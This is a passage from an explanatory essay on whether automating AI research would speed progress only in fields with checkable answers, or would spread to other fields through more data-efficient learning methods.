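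This could happen because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. Naam expects superhuman AI in such fields and thinks some already have it, but he doesn't expect the same skill to appear automatically in fields without clear answers. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly argues that automating AI research need not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

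Patel draws a different conclusion from the same fact. Noahpinion quotes Patel's argument that AI should come to surpass people at AI research, as it did in competitive programming, because the results can be checked. Patel calculates that an automated researcher working nonstop at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week. By Greenblatt's formula, this would make algorithmic research about nine times as fast if compute stayed the same. Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, which could widen the range of tasks that AI learns.

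Whether a narrow acceleration would spread to other fields depends largely on how much data AI needs to learn something new. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' view that automated researchers would invent a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does. AI could then learn other fields from a small amount of real-world data. Cunningham and colleagues also think a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover such a method along the way.

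AI researchers could test a method like that on a computer by training a model on a few examples from an unfamiliar field and measuring how well it does on the rest. So AI might be well suited to making the discovery that would spread the acceleration. But the test only works in fields with reliable answers, and it can't show whether a model has learned to make good decisions when the results take years to appear.
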